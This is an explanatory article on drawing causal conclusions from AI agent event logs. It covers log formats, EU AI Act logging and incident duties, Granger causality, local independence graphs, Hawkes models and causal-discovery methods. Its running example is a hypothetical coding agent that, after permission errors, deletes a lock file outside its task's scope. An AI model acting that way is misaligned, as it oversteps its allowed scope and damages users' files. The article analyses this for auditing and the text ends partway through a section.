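# When Event Logs Support Causal Claims About AI System Behavior

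## What agent logs record and what auditors claim from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. It reads files, runs commands or sends messages, then uses the results to choose the next step. The software around it writes an event log, which records the time and type of each event. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. A transcript is the full text of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results. Companies keep these records to control costs and find bugs. Auditors, who may be a company's own staff, outside investigators or regulators, also use them to explain harm, such as why an agent deleted a file it should have left alone.

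A log shows which events came before the deletion, but not whether any of them caused it. That depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no log contains. Statistical methods can identify which types of event in a large log predict others, but these predictive relations reveal causes only under certain conditions.

Demand for such explanations will probably grow. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them.

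### The contents of a log

Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Mining*, describe a log format that they built at the software company SAP and tried out on a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. They print the start of one run, in which a customer orders an espresso:

| Time (3 November 2025) | Event type | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 09:28:38.479 | prompt | the customer's message |
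| 09:28:38.482 | agent_start | agent name: Order Agent |
| 09:28:38.483 | call_llm | model gpt-4.1-2025-04-14; 372 tokens in, 27 out; duration 691 ms |
| 09:28:39.178 | execute_tool | tool process_order; arguments with the order and the customer; duration 3.7 s |

All four events share a case identifier, which ties them to one conversation. The model call began at 38.483 seconds and took 691 milliseconds, so it ended about four milliseconds before the tool call began. The time field therefore marks the start of an operation. The tool ran for 3.7 seconds, and the agent could not have received the outcome until it finished. An auditor who dated a tool's failure by the time field would place it too early. Several other faults in records can also distort an analysis.

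The format also has no separate event type for failures. Vu and colleagues store a failure as an error field and an error message attached to the operation that failed. Before tool errors can be counted, someone therefore has to decide whether a timeout or a search that returns nothing counts as one. Two companies can fill in the same fields and mean different things by them, a problem Wang and colleagues found across the 90 studies they reviewed.

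Many logs also carry a parent identifier, which links each operation to the one that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for tracing software, defines a standard record for model calls that produce a response or request a tool. These conventions are still in development. A parent identifier is closer to causal information than a timestamp because it shows which operation started which, but it does not show which of the thousands of words in the input led the model to request one tool rather than another.

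The model version matters. If a company switches models in March and the log doesn't record the version, entries from January to June mix the behavior of two agents, and any two events that became more common in March will appear related. Wang and colleagues list other content that logging systems may or may not capture, including permissions and any reasoning the model writes out. Permissions are directly relevant to harm because, without a record of what the agent was allowed to access or change, an auditor cannot easily tell whether a deletion was within the scope of its task.

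Auditors usually start with what preceded an action. The trigger may be a user's message, as with the espresso, or a message from another agent. In the 371 runs that Vu and colleagues collected, the Order Agent handed work to the Inventory Agent 191 times and to the Customer Service Agent 66 times. Perhaps most often, the trigger is the result of the previous tool call, which becomes part of the model's input for its next decision. Agents can also run on a schedule, for example to check a mailbox every hour. The SAP format has no event type for a timer, so a scheduled run would presumably begin with an agent_start and no prompt before it. An auditor who overlooks the timer may look for the cause among earlier events that did not trigger the run.

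### An error, a retry and a deletion

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clear out a project's temporary folder. The agent runs a delete command, which fails with a "permission denied" error (E). It retries the same command (R), which also fails. It then deletes a lock file outside the scope of the task, in a neighboring folder (D), apparently to unlock the temporary folder. All three events happen within a minute. Their order suggests, but only weakly supports, the explanation that the error blocked the agent's plan and the agent's persistence then led to the damage, though that explanation may be right.

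To go further, an auditor needs many runs and two concepts, history and intensity. The history at a given moment is everything logged before it, or only the events of chosen types. Just before the deletion, the full history includes the developer's message, the error and the retry, while the history of E includes only the times of tool errors. The intensity of an event type is its expected rate at a moment, given the history. It can change from one second to the next, even when no event of that type occurs.

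Say a company's log covers 1,000 hours of agent working time and contains 20 deletions outside the task, or 0.02 per hour. The auditor sorts the time by its history and finds that 100 hours fall within ten minutes after a tool error and 900 do not. Eleven of the deletions lie in the 100 hours and nine in the 900. The estimated intensity of D is thus 0.11 per hour shortly after an error and 0.01 per hour otherwise. In any single minute, the chance of a deletion is about 1 in 550 in the one case and 1 in 6,000 in the other. (Twenty deletions are few, and a real analysis would have to state how uncertain these rates are.)

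An auditor might conclude from an elevenfold difference that errors lead to deletions. The meaning of that claim depends on the idea of an intervention, which is an outside change that sets an event, or the rate of an event type, and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. For example, an engineer might change the delete tool so that it no longer fails, while keeping the model, its instructions and its tasks the same. If the engineer also installed a newer model that week, the combined change would affect how the agent responds to errors as well as how often it meets them, so it would not be an intervention on E alone.

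A hidden common cause is an unrecorded process that affects two recorded event types. For example, some workspaces may be badly set up, with folders that belong to several users. This could make commands fail and, separately, lead the agent to misidentify which files are part of its task. Errors and deletions would then cluster in the same workspaces even if the errors had no effect on the agents.

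A mediator is an event type through which another event type affects a third. If errors (E) make agents retry (R), and errors lead to deletions (D) only because those retries go wrong, then R is a mediator between E and D.

### Four claims about the same two events

Audit reports contain sentences like "Deletions are linked to tool errors," which can mean at least four things.

It can mean that E and D occur together, which is true if runs with an error contain a deletion more often than runs without one. The order of the two does not matter, and neither does anything else in the log. Differences in run length alone will produce this pattern, because longer runs contain more events of every kind. The process graphs that Vu and colleagues draw from their coffee-shop log count how often one activity directly follows another, so they show the same kind of association with order added. They write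 that recording individual model calls, tool calls and handoffs will enable "precise root cause analysis". That analysis surely needs such records, but counting which activity follows which does not provide it.

It can mean that E helps to predict D. To test this, an auditor checks whether the intensity of D, given the whole recorded history, changes when the history of E is left out. If it does not change, statisticians call D locally independent of E. Comparing 0.11 with 0.01 is only a partial test, because it ignores the rest of the history. For example, agents may also retry after a slow response or an empty result. If those retries precede deletions just as often as retries after an error do, and errors without a retry precede no deletions, then an auditor who already knows about the retry learns nothing more from the error.

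Most readers will take the claim to mean that preventing E would lower the rate of D, so that an intervention that removed the errors would result in fewer deletions. If the errors cause the whole difference in the example, removing them would bring all 1,000 hours to the lower rate, and the 20 deletions would fall to about 10. If badly set-up workspaces cause both the errors and the deletions, there would still be 20 deletions. The log is the same in both cases. Preventing E can also reduce D when E does not help predict D in the sense just given. If E leads to D only through R, the error adds nothing to a forecast that already includes the retry, but removing the error would still prevent the retry and therefore the deletion.

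Finally, the sentence can mean that this E caused this D, that is, that in this run, with everything else unchanged, the agent would not have deleted the lock file if the first command had succeeded. General rates cannot establish this. At the background rate of 0.01 per hour, the 100 hours after an error would have contained about one deletion anyway. So even if errors raise the rate and never prevent a deletion, roughly one of the eleven deletions would have happened regardless, and the rates don't identify which one. An unchanged overall rate doesn't rule out individual causation either. An error may lead one agent to delete a file and another to stop and ask the user, preventing a deletion that would otherwise have happened. If the two effects balanced, preventing errors would not change the overall rate, even though some errors had caused deletions.

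The claim an auditor needs depends on how it will be used. A monitor that pauses an agent for human review after every tool error requires only that errors predict deletions. On the figures above, it would cover a tenth of the working time and 11 of the 20 deletions, and it would still work if a hidden common cause produced both errors and deletions, as long as the pattern held. A team that spends a month making its tools more reliable is assuming that preventing errors will prevent deletions. If the workspaces cause both, the team will still have its 20 deletions but will no longer have the errors that warned of them. A customer who wants compensation for one lost file has little use for either claim and needs an account of that particular run.

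More detailed logging does not close these gaps on its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that "detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence" and that an analyst has to match each claim to evidence and to a way of checking it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act now imposes duties concerning both logs and causal findings for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and systems tied to the safety of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Being an agent does not in itself make a system high-risk, so the coding agent in the example would fall outside these rules unless somebody put it to a listed use.

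The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The article mostly specifies the purposes of the logs rather than the fields they must contain. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. It does not expressly require a parent identifier, a model version or a record of what triggered an action. A provider could plausibly comply with Article 12 and still keep logs that support few causal claims.

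Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to RGPD's reprint of *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. Deployers, the organizations that use a system, have the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* text. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Six months of logs will contain few examples of a rare event. An agent that works 100 hours a month and deletes files at the rate in the example would leave about 12 deletions to study.

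None of these three articles applies yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason was that standards and national authorities were late.

Article 73, on serious incidents, is in a different chapter and kept its original date, 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page also gives. It is less clear how much the article requires of anyone today, because it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues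 that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If a person has died, suspicion of a causal link is enough. Even if the provider is still unsure of the cause, it must report at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first.

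The link in question is between the system and the harm, not between two events in a log. If an agent deleted a file and this led to a serious harm, the system's part may be plain from the transcript, whatever role the tool error played. The error matters at the next step, when Article 73 obliges the provider to investigate and take corrective action. A corrective action is an intervention, and it will work only if the underlying claim about prevention is true. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives reporting two aims that also call for different kinds of claims. One is early warning of "potentially harmful patterns", for which prediction may be enough. The other is the accountability of providers, which in a disputed case is likely to depend on what happened in a single run.

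Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who repairs the delete tool on the day of the incident to see whether the deletions stop could breach that rule and destroy evidence. For many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, the report goes to the AI Office, the EU-level supervisor, rather than to a national authority. The July 2026 amendments allow that office to order access to a system and to make an operator retain the data needed to assess compliance. A retention order could preserve a log beyond the six-month minimum, and access to the system might let investigators run the agent again instead of only reading about what it did.

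## What it means for one event type to depend on another

An auditor who writes that tool errors help to predict deletions is comparing two forecasts, one that uses the history of errors and one that ignores it. The comparison comes from economics. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that a series Y causes a series X if "we are better able to predict" X from all available information than from the same information without Y. He judged a forecast by the variance of its error, σ². With U for all the information available up to the previous moment, his condition is

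$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y)$$

If the two variances are equal, Y is Granger non-causal for X, which means Y's past adds nothing to the prediction. Amblard and Michel (2012) recount in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had suggested the idea in 1956. One of his examples was the morning temperature in Albany and in Boston. Weather there mostly moves from west to east, so Albany's past should improve a forecast for Boston more than Boston's past improves one for Albany.

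Granger called U the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definitions, because nobody has all the information in the universe. In practice, U is limited to the recorded series, so the result depends on which series those are. If an omitted series drives both X and Y, the test can find what Granger called spurious causality. Recording more series can also make a dependence disappear. Amblard and Michel describe a chain in which x passes its value, with some noise, to y one step later, and y passes its own to z. The past of x does improve the forecast of z when the data contain only x and z, but not when they also contain y.

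Granger used linear forecasts, which are easy to compute but can miss a dependence entirely. In another of Amblard and Michel's examples, the next value of x depends on the square of y, where y is as often negative as positive. Including y does not improve a linear forecast of x, even though y drives x. Modern definitions therefore use conditional independence instead of forecast error. X does not depend on Y if, given the past of everything else on record, the past of Y provides no information about the present of X.

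Granger's series have one value per month or quarter, whereas an event log records events at irregular times. An auditor could test hourly counts of errors, retries and deletions, but these counts would hide the order of events within each hour. The error, retry and deletion in the earlier example happened within a minute, so they would probably fall in the same hour. Granger warned of this problem in economic data, where long sampling periods can make a one-way mechanism look like feedback or a delayed effect look instantaneous. A definition that uses exact times does not require choosing a period.

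### Local independence

The statistician Tore Schweder defined this kind of dependence in 1970. In *Composable Markov Processes*, a working paper behind the published article, he called its absence "force independence" and illustrated the idea with a telephone exchange that sends each call to the first free line. Line 2 receives a new call only when line 1 is busy, so the rate at which line 2 fills depends on line 1, but line 1 fills at the same rate whatever happens on line 2.

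Schweder's version covered Markov processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state. Aalen (1987), in *Dynamic modelling and causality*, argued that statisticians could drop that restriction and use much more general dynamic models. Didelez (2007), in *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence*, extended the definition from two event types to any number, which is the form needed to analyze an agent log.

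Write $H_t$ for the full recorded history just before time t, and $H_t^{-E}$ for the same history with every tool error struck out. Write $\lambda_D(t \mid H)$ for the intensity of deletions at time t given a history H. Deletions are locally independent of errors, given the rest of the log, if

$$\lambda_D(t \mid H_t) = \lambda_D(t \mid H_t^{-E}) \quad \text{at every time } t$$

The rest of the log includes earlier deletions. Didelez always keeps the past of the event type under study, because most processes depend on their own past. For example, an agent that has just deleted one wrong file may well delete another soon.

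The equality concerns only the immediate future, hence the word "local". If an error raises the rate of retries, and a retry raises the rate of deletions, then an error at noon can leave the intensity of deletions at noon unchanged and still make a deletion by 12:10 more likely. The definition does not count this as a dependence of D on E, because the retry enters the history when it happens and accounts for the change in the intensity of deletions.

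Local dependence can hold in only one direction. Didelez's example is a 1980 analysis by Aalen and colleagues of women who might develop a certain skin disease. The intensity of the disease was higher after menopause, but the intensity of menopause was the same whether or not a woman had the disease. The disease was therefore locally dependent on menopause, while menopause was locally independent of the disease. A correlation between the two ages of onset would not have shown this, because correlation has no direction. Local dependence is also not transitive, so R can depend on E, and D on R, without D depending on E.

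Didelez makes two technical points that matter for agent logs. First, she assumes that no two events happen at exactly the same time, because the definition is meant to explain events by the past. If two types of event can coincide, she treats the coincidence as its own event type. Second, when a process stops, every other event trivially depends on the stop. After a patient dies, for example, the intensity of every other event is zero. The end of a run has the same effect on an agent's log. She therefore claims independence only for the time before the stop, and an auditor who follows her would compare intensities only while the agent is running.

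### The dependence graph

With more than a few event types, a graph is easier to use than a list of equations. A dependence graph (usually called a local independence graph in the literature) has one node for each event type and an arrow from one type to another if the second is not locally independent of the first, given all the remaining types. Arrows can run both ways between two nodes and can form loops. If errors lead to retries and retries to deletions, with no other dependence, the graph is E → R → D.

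Errors can still lead to deletions through retries, even though no arrow runs from E to D. Mogensen and Hansen (2018), in *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs*, illustrate a missing arrow with the dispute over gateway drugs. In their hypothetical model, hard drug use is locally independent of alcohol use, given the history of marijuana use and everything else in the model. Alcohol use could then influence hard drug use only through one of those other processes.

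Didelez shows that, under mild conditions, the intensity of each event type depends only on its own history and the histories of the types with an arrow into it. Analysts can therefore model each type separately, which makes it much easier to estimate a graph from data. One of the conditions is that the event types differ enough from one another, and a log can easily violate it. Suppose the logging software writes a "tool error" event and, a few milliseconds later, an "alert" event for the same failure. Once a forecast of retries uses one of these types, adding the other improves it little or not at all. A test that controls for all other types could then omit both arrows into retries, even though the failures drive the retries. The auditor has to merge such duplicates before running the test.

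Time order gives these graphs an advantage over causal diagrams of variables measured only once. Several of those diagrams can imply the same independences, so even unlimited data would not distinguish them. Mogensen and Hansen point out that two different dependence graphs always imply different independences, as long as the log records every process in the system. If the log misses some processes, this is no longer guaranteed, and an arrow between two recorded types may reflect an unrecorded process.

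### Reading independence off the graph

Auditors often want to know whether a dependence still holds when they leave out part of the log, perhaps because one event type is unreliable. Didelez's rule for checking this, δ-separation (delta-separation), uses only the graph of which event types depend on which.

Suppose deletions also lead to errors, because later commands look for files that no longer exist. The graph is now a loop, E → R → D → E. *Asymmetric Separation for Local Independence Graphs* (Didelez, 2012) uses a graph of this shape with other labels. The auditor asks whether D is locally independent of E given the history of R.

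The first step is to list the trails from E to D. A trail follows arrows in either direction and visits no node twice. The two trails here are E → R → D and the arrow D → E followed backwards.

The next step is to discard every trail that uses an arrow leaving the target, D. This removes the backward trail. Such arrows concern what happens after a deletion, and the auditor is asking what comes before it.

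The next step is to check whether the nodes kept in the analysis block the remaining trails. A node whose history the auditor keeps blocks a trail if one of the trail's arrows enters it and the other leaves it, or if both leave it. In E → R → D, one arrow enters R and the other leaves it. The auditor has kept R, so no trail is open, and D is locally independent of E given R. If the auditor had left R out, the trail would have been open, and errors could have helped to predict deletions.

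With the roles swapped, E is not locally independent of D given R. The arrow D → E counts because it points into the target, E, and no node on it could block it. An ordinary correlation-based rule would have to give the same answer in both directions.

A collider is a node where two arrows on a trail meet head to head. Unlike other nodes, it blocks the trail unless the auditor keeps it or something downstream of it. A trail with only three nodes can't show this. On E → R ← D, for instance, the last arrow points away from the target D, so the trail is already excluded.

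In Didelez's four-node example, nurses visit elderly people at home. The timing of visits depends only on the availability of nurses. Visits affect survival only by changing the rate of hospital stays. Health affects both hospital stays and survival, and hospital stays in turn affect health and survival. If the data contain all four processes, death is locally independent of the visits. If health is unmeasured, the analyst has only the visits, hospital stays and deaths. Keeping hospitalization in the analysis blocks the trail visits → hospitalization → death. But hospitalization is also a collider on visits → hospitalization ← health → death, so keeping it opens that trail and makes death locally dependent on the visits.

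If someone goes into hospital despite a recent visit from a nurse, the illness was probably serious. Without a visit, it may have been a minor complaint that a nurse could have treated. Among hospital patients, a recent visit therefore carries information about health, which predicts death. Didelez finds this "rather surprising", since nothing about the patient influences when the visits are scheduled.

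The same problem can arise in agent logs. Suppose some tasks are urgent, the log does not record which, and urgency makes an agent both quicker to retry and more careless about what it deletes. Controlling for retries then opens the trail from errors to retries to urgency to deletions. A retry with no error before it suggests an urgent task, and so a higher rate of deletions. A retry just after an error is weaker evidence of urgency, because the error may explain it. Retries after an error could therefore be followed by fewer deletions than other retries, even if errors do not make an agent more careful. If retries themselves lead to deletions, leaving them out of the analysis does not help, because that opens the trail E → R → D. With urgency unrecorded, neither choice makes errors and deletions locally independent.

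Under this rule, a separation in the graph implies local independence, but an open trail does not guarantee dependence. Errors might raise the rate of deletions through retries and lower it through questions to the user. In an analysis that omitted both retries and questions, the two effects could cancel exactly. Mogensen (2023), in *Faithful graphical representations of local independence*, studies faithfulness, the assumption that no such coincidences occur. Methods that learn a graph from data need some version of this assumption, though often a weaker one.

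### The Hawkes model

So far the intensity could be any function of the history. To calculate anything, an auditor needs a formula. The most common choice is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and which found early uses in the study of aftershocks and of firing neurons. Each event in it temporarily raises the rates of certain event types:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_{j} \; \sum_{s \,<\, t} \varphi_{ij}(t - s)$$

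The left side is the intensity of event type i at time t. The base rate $\mu_i$ is the rate at which events of type i occur without a trigger in the log. The outer sum runs over all recorded event types j, including i itself, and the inner sum runs over the times s of past events of type j. The kernel from j to i, $\varphi_{ij}$, is never negative, and its value $\varphi_{ij}(u)$ is the amount by which one event of type j raises the rate of type i after a delay u.

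Eichler, Dahlhaus and Dueck (2016), in *Graphical Modeling for Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Nonparametric Link Functions*, show that in this model type j is Granger non-causal for type i exactly when the kernel from j to i is zero at every delay. They add that Granger non-causality and local independence are equivalent for such processes. If the kernel is zero, events of type j do not appear in the formula for type i's intensity, so removing them from the history does not change it. If the kernel is not zero, each type j event shifts the intensity by an amount that the other histories cannot reproduce. The dependence graph therefore shows which kernels are not zero, and we can determine whether type i depends on type j by checking one function instead of every possible history.

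The assumptions that make the model convenient also limit what it can represent. Because kernels can't be negative, it can't represent an error that lowers the rate of deletions by making an agent stop and ask its user. Because contributions add up, a retry has the same effect after an error as after a slow response. Eichler and colleagues mention that neuroscientists built nonlinear versions partly to allow for inhibition. The result about zero kernels does not automatically carry over to those models.

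The area under a kernel is the expected number of events of type i that one event of type j triggers directly. The influence matrix collects these numbers. The matrix below is an invented example for the coding agent, with rates chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. These rates describe a much more careless agent than the one with 20 deletions in 1,000 hours.

| Event type | Base rate per hour | Triggered directly by one E | Triggered directly by one R | Triggered directly by one D |
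|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (tool error) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R (retry) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D (deletion outside the task) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The graph is E → R → D again, with retries also triggering further retries. Base rates alone would suggest one deletion every hundred hours. The long-run rate is much higher, because it includes the triggered events. Call the long-run rates $m_E$, $m_R$ and $m_D$. Each equals the base rate plus whatever the other events contribute:

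$$m_E = 1$$

$$m_R = 0.2 + 0.5\,m_E + 0.3\,m_R$$

$$m_D = 0.01 + 0.2\,m_R$$

Nothing in the log triggers errors, so they stay at 1 per hour. Substituting this rate into the second line gives $0.7\,m_R = 0.7$, so retries also run at 1 per hour. Deletions run at 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 per hour. In 1,000 hours the auditor should expect about 1,000 errors, 1,000 retries and 210 deletions. Of the retries, 200 would have no trigger in the log, 500 would follow from errors and 300 from other retries. Only 10 of the 210 deletions would be background events.

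Eichler and colleagues give the general solution in matrix form. With A for the influence matrix, μ for the list of base rates and I for the identity matrix,

$$m = (I - A)^{-1}\mu$$

The inverse adds up chains of every length, such as an error that triggers a retry that triggers another retry, so it also contains the total effects calculated in a later section. The formula requires that these chains die out, which they do here because one retry triggers only 0.3 others on average. If each retry triggered 1 or more others on average, retries would multiply without limit.

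Long-run rates don't describe timing, which depends on the shape of the kernels. Let every kernel in the example start at its highest value and fade exponentially, with an average delay of ten minutes. The kernel from retries to deletions is then $0.2 \times 6e^{-6u}$, with u in hours. Suppose a tool error occurs after a quiet spell. The intensity of retries jumps from 0.2 to 3.2 per hour, while that of deletions stays at 0.01. Two minutes later the agent retries, and the intensity of deletions jumps to 1.21. If nothing else happens, it falls to about 0.45 ten minutes after the retry. The zero in the matrix means that the error never directly changes the intensity of deletions.

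If the retries are removed from the log, an auditor who knows only when errors happened would expect about 0.07 deletions per hour when there has been no error for a long time. This is the base rate of 0.01 plus the deletions that follow retries not caused by errors. Twelve minutes after a single error, the auditor would expect about 0.33 per hour, nearly five times as many. A graph of errors and deletions alone would therefore have an arrow from E to D. Removing the retries from the log added this arrow, although the agent and its errors stayed the same.

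### Didelez's warning about arrows

The influence matrix is not necessarily a list of causes, although the word "triggers" comes with the Hawkes model. Didelez warns that, without further assumptions, the arrows in dependence graphs "do not necessarily represent causal dependencies", just as correlation does not imply causation. An intensity describes what to expect after observing a certain history, not after an intervention such as setting the home visits to once a week. For example, badly set-up workspaces could account for some or all of the 0.2 deletions per retry.

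Didelez does name one assumption that would support a causal reading: that the graph includes every relevant process. This is a weaker version of Granger's "all the information in the universe", and a later section covers the conditions in detail. She doubts that even her own example would meet it. The graph of home visits includes health but omits particular illnesses and the death of a partner, either of which might affect how long someone lives.

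## How dependence graphs are estimated and how accurate they are

The influence matrix for the coding agent used invented numbers. A real auditor has only the log and must estimate the rates and the arrows from it. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in the kinds of influence they can represent. If the logged events influence each other in a way the method cannot represent, more data may not correct the graph.

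### Fitting a Hawkes model

The usual approach is maximum likelihood, which chooses the base rates and kernels that make the recorded log most probable. For a log that runs from time 0 to T, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\sum_i \left[ \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{events of type } i} \log \lambda_i(s) \;-\; \int_0^T \lambda_i(t)\,dt \right]$$

The inner sum is higher when the model gives type i a high intensity at the times when events of type i happened. The integral subtracts the model's intensity over the whole period, so a model cannot score well by constantly predicting deletions.

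Xu, Farajtabar and Zha (2016), in *Learning Granger Causality for Hawkes Processes*, build each kernel from bell-shaped curves at fixed delays and estimate the height of each curve, which cannot be negative. Their algorithm first divides the credit for each event among its possible sources. In the earlier example, the intensity of deletions ten minutes after a retry was about 0.45 per hour, with 0.44 from the retry and 0.01 from the base rate, so the algorithm would attribute a deletion at that moment 98% to the retry and 2% to the base rate. It then re-estimates the kernels from these shares. If 1,000 retries are credited with a total of 200 deletions, the new estimate is 0.2 deletions per retry. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

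Some deletions will follow unrelated events by chance, so a fit that only maximizes likelihood tends to give almost every pair of event types a small positive kernel. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with each kernel's overall size. The penalty is meant to shrink weak kernels to zero at every delay, which removes their arrows from the graph. In simulated logs with five event types, the penalized fit to 500 sequences found the right zero kernels, while the unpenalized fit sometimes missed them.

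Idé, Kollias and colleagues (2021), in *Cardinality-Regularized Hawkes-Granger Model*, proved that penalties of this kind cannot produce exact zeros in such an algorithm. Let x be the expected number of deletions that one error triggers directly, g the number of deletions currently credited to errors, and h the number of errors in the log. The part of the objective that depends on x is roughly

$$g \ln x - h x$$

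which is highest at x = g/h. Subtracting a penalty of τx moves the maximum to g/(h + τ). This is smaller, but it is still above zero whenever g is. The optimum can never be zero itself, because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero. The zeros in earlier work are therefore numerical artifacts, which depend on where the software cuts off small values.

Idé and colleagues instead subtract a fixed penalty τ from the objective for each arrow, whatever its strength. An arrow stays only if raising x above a tiny value ε improves the objective by more than τ. Suppose the log has 1,000 errors, ε is 0.001 and τ is 2. If three deletions are credited to errors by chance, the best x is 0.003 and the improvement is about 1.3, so the arrow is removed. If 200 deletions are credited to 1,000 retries, the improvement is about 861, so the arrow stays.

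They tested this on five simulated logs, each with about 1,000 events of five types and two true arrows out of 20 possible. They compared methods at the setting where each was equally good at finding true arrows and at leaving out false ones. At that setting, their method scored 1.00, compared with 0.43 and 0.31 for two neural methods that needed the events converted into counts per time window. Finding that setting requires knowing the true graph. When the graph is unknown, they suggest choosing the settings by Akaike's information criterion, which in effect subtracts one point from the log-likelihood for each parameter in the model.

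### Influence that a Hawkes model misses

Both methods rely on the Hawkes model, which cannot represent errors making deletions less likely. Its kernels cannot be negative, so the fitted kernel will be zero and the graph will have no arrow from errors to deletions. The auditor will then report local independence where there is a strong dependence. The estimated base rate of deletions will also be too low, because it averages in the periods after errors, when deletions are less likely.

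Interactions between events cause a different mistake. Suppose half of all retries follow an error, and a retry triggers 0.4 deletions on average if it follows an error and none otherwise. A model that gives every retry the same effect will estimate about 0.2 deletions per retry, which is too low for retries that follow an error and too high for the rest. It may also attribute part of the effect to the errors themselves, and then predict deletions after errors that no retry followed.

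Neural networks can represent both patterns, but they have no kernel that an auditor can check for zero. Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020) address this in *CAUSE*. They first train a network to predict the intensity of every event type from the history. They then use integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each past event contributed compared with a history in which the event types are blank. The score for an arrow from j to i is the average contribution of type j events to the predictions for type i, and it can be negative.

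They compared their method with others, including the Hawkes model of Xu and colleagues, on simulated data with known graphs. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Influence in the simulated data | AUC, Hawkes model | AUC, CAUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Events raise rates | 0.997 | 0.920 |
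| Events lower rates | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Two event types act together | 0.876 | 0.991 |

The Hawkes model was nearly perfect on data that met its assumptions, but no better than guessing when some event types inhibited others. Interactions between event types reduced its accuracy much less, probably because when two types raise a rate together, the effect of each still looks like excitation on its own.

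CAUSE returns scores, so someone must choose how high a score must be to count as an arrow. It also averages positive and negative contributions, so an error that sometimes leads to a deletion and sometimes prevents one could score near zero.

### Matching individual events

Cüppers, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery from Event Sequences by Local Cause-Effect Attribution*, model individual events rather than rates. In their model, each event of a cause type either triggers one event of the effect type after a random delay or triggers nothing. Events without a trigger are noise and arrive at a constant rate. Their algorithm, CASCADE, looks for the graph that gives the shortest description of the log, counting the bits needed to encode the graph, its parameters and the event times. It includes an arrow from errors to retries if knowing when the errors occurred saves more bits in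 describing the retry times than it takes to encode the arrow.

This model also allows only excitation, meaning that events can trigger other events but not suppress them. One event cannot trigger several others of the same type, and two events cannot jointly trigger a third. The graph also cannot contain loops, which is a serious limit for modeling agents. CASCADE could not represent retries that trigger further retries, or deletions that cause later errors.

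*Causal Discovery from Interval-Based Event Sequences* (Cornanguer, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2026) introduces Niagara, a successor that relaxes some of these limits. Niagara gives each event a start and an end, and can represent one event triggering another only while a third is in progress, or only while it is not. This suits agent logs, where a tool call can last several seconds and a command may fail only because another agent is still writing to the same file. The released version handles up to two interacting causes per effect and still excludes loops.

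### Testing a single arrow

An auditor can test a single arrow directly, such as the one from errors to deletions. *Local Independence Testing for Point Processes* (2021) describes a test that first models the intensity of deletions using the event types the auditor wants to keep in the analysis. It then adds a term for past errors and checks whether that term is zero. At the 5% level, the test should produce a false arrow in only 5% of the cases where no dependence exists. That rate is no longer guaranteed if the first model is wrong, because the term for past errors can then reflect effects the model left out.

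*Nonparametric Conditional Local Independence Testing* (2022) presents a test that does not assume one formula for the intensity. In simulations, the test had some power to detect a dependence in every setting tried, including some in which a test based on hazard ratios, a standard tool in medical statistics, had none. But it needs a lot of data, and in one setting its power did not settle until the sample size reached about 2,000. If each run of an agent counts as one observation, a small company may not have that many comparable runs.

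Logs with very many event types need another approach, because the number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of types. *seq2cause* (Math, 2026) trains a network similar to a language model to predict the next event in a sequence. Wherever type v follows type u, the method compares the predicted probability of v with and without u among its known causes, then sums the log ratios. It draws an arrow from u to v if the sum exceeds a fixed penalty plus an allowance for the network's prediction errors.

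Math writes that better prediction tightens the causal guarantees "for free". These guarantees concern the error in estimating dependence, and they assume that the log omits no common cause, which a better network cannot ensure.

### Accuracy where the graph is known

Most comparisons report precision, the share of drawn arrows that are correct, and recall, the share of true arrows that the method draws. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

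Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Concurrent Causal Discovery for Topological Event Sequences*, compared nine methods on two simulated datasets and two logs of alarms from real telecom networks. The real logs contain 64,599 and 48,573 events from more than 400 devices each, and come with a reference graph of which alarms cause which. Their method, a neural network that also uses the map of connections between devices, had the highest F1 on all four. The table compares its F1 with the F1 from drawing every possible arrow. The number of true arrows and the last column are calculated from the published scores.

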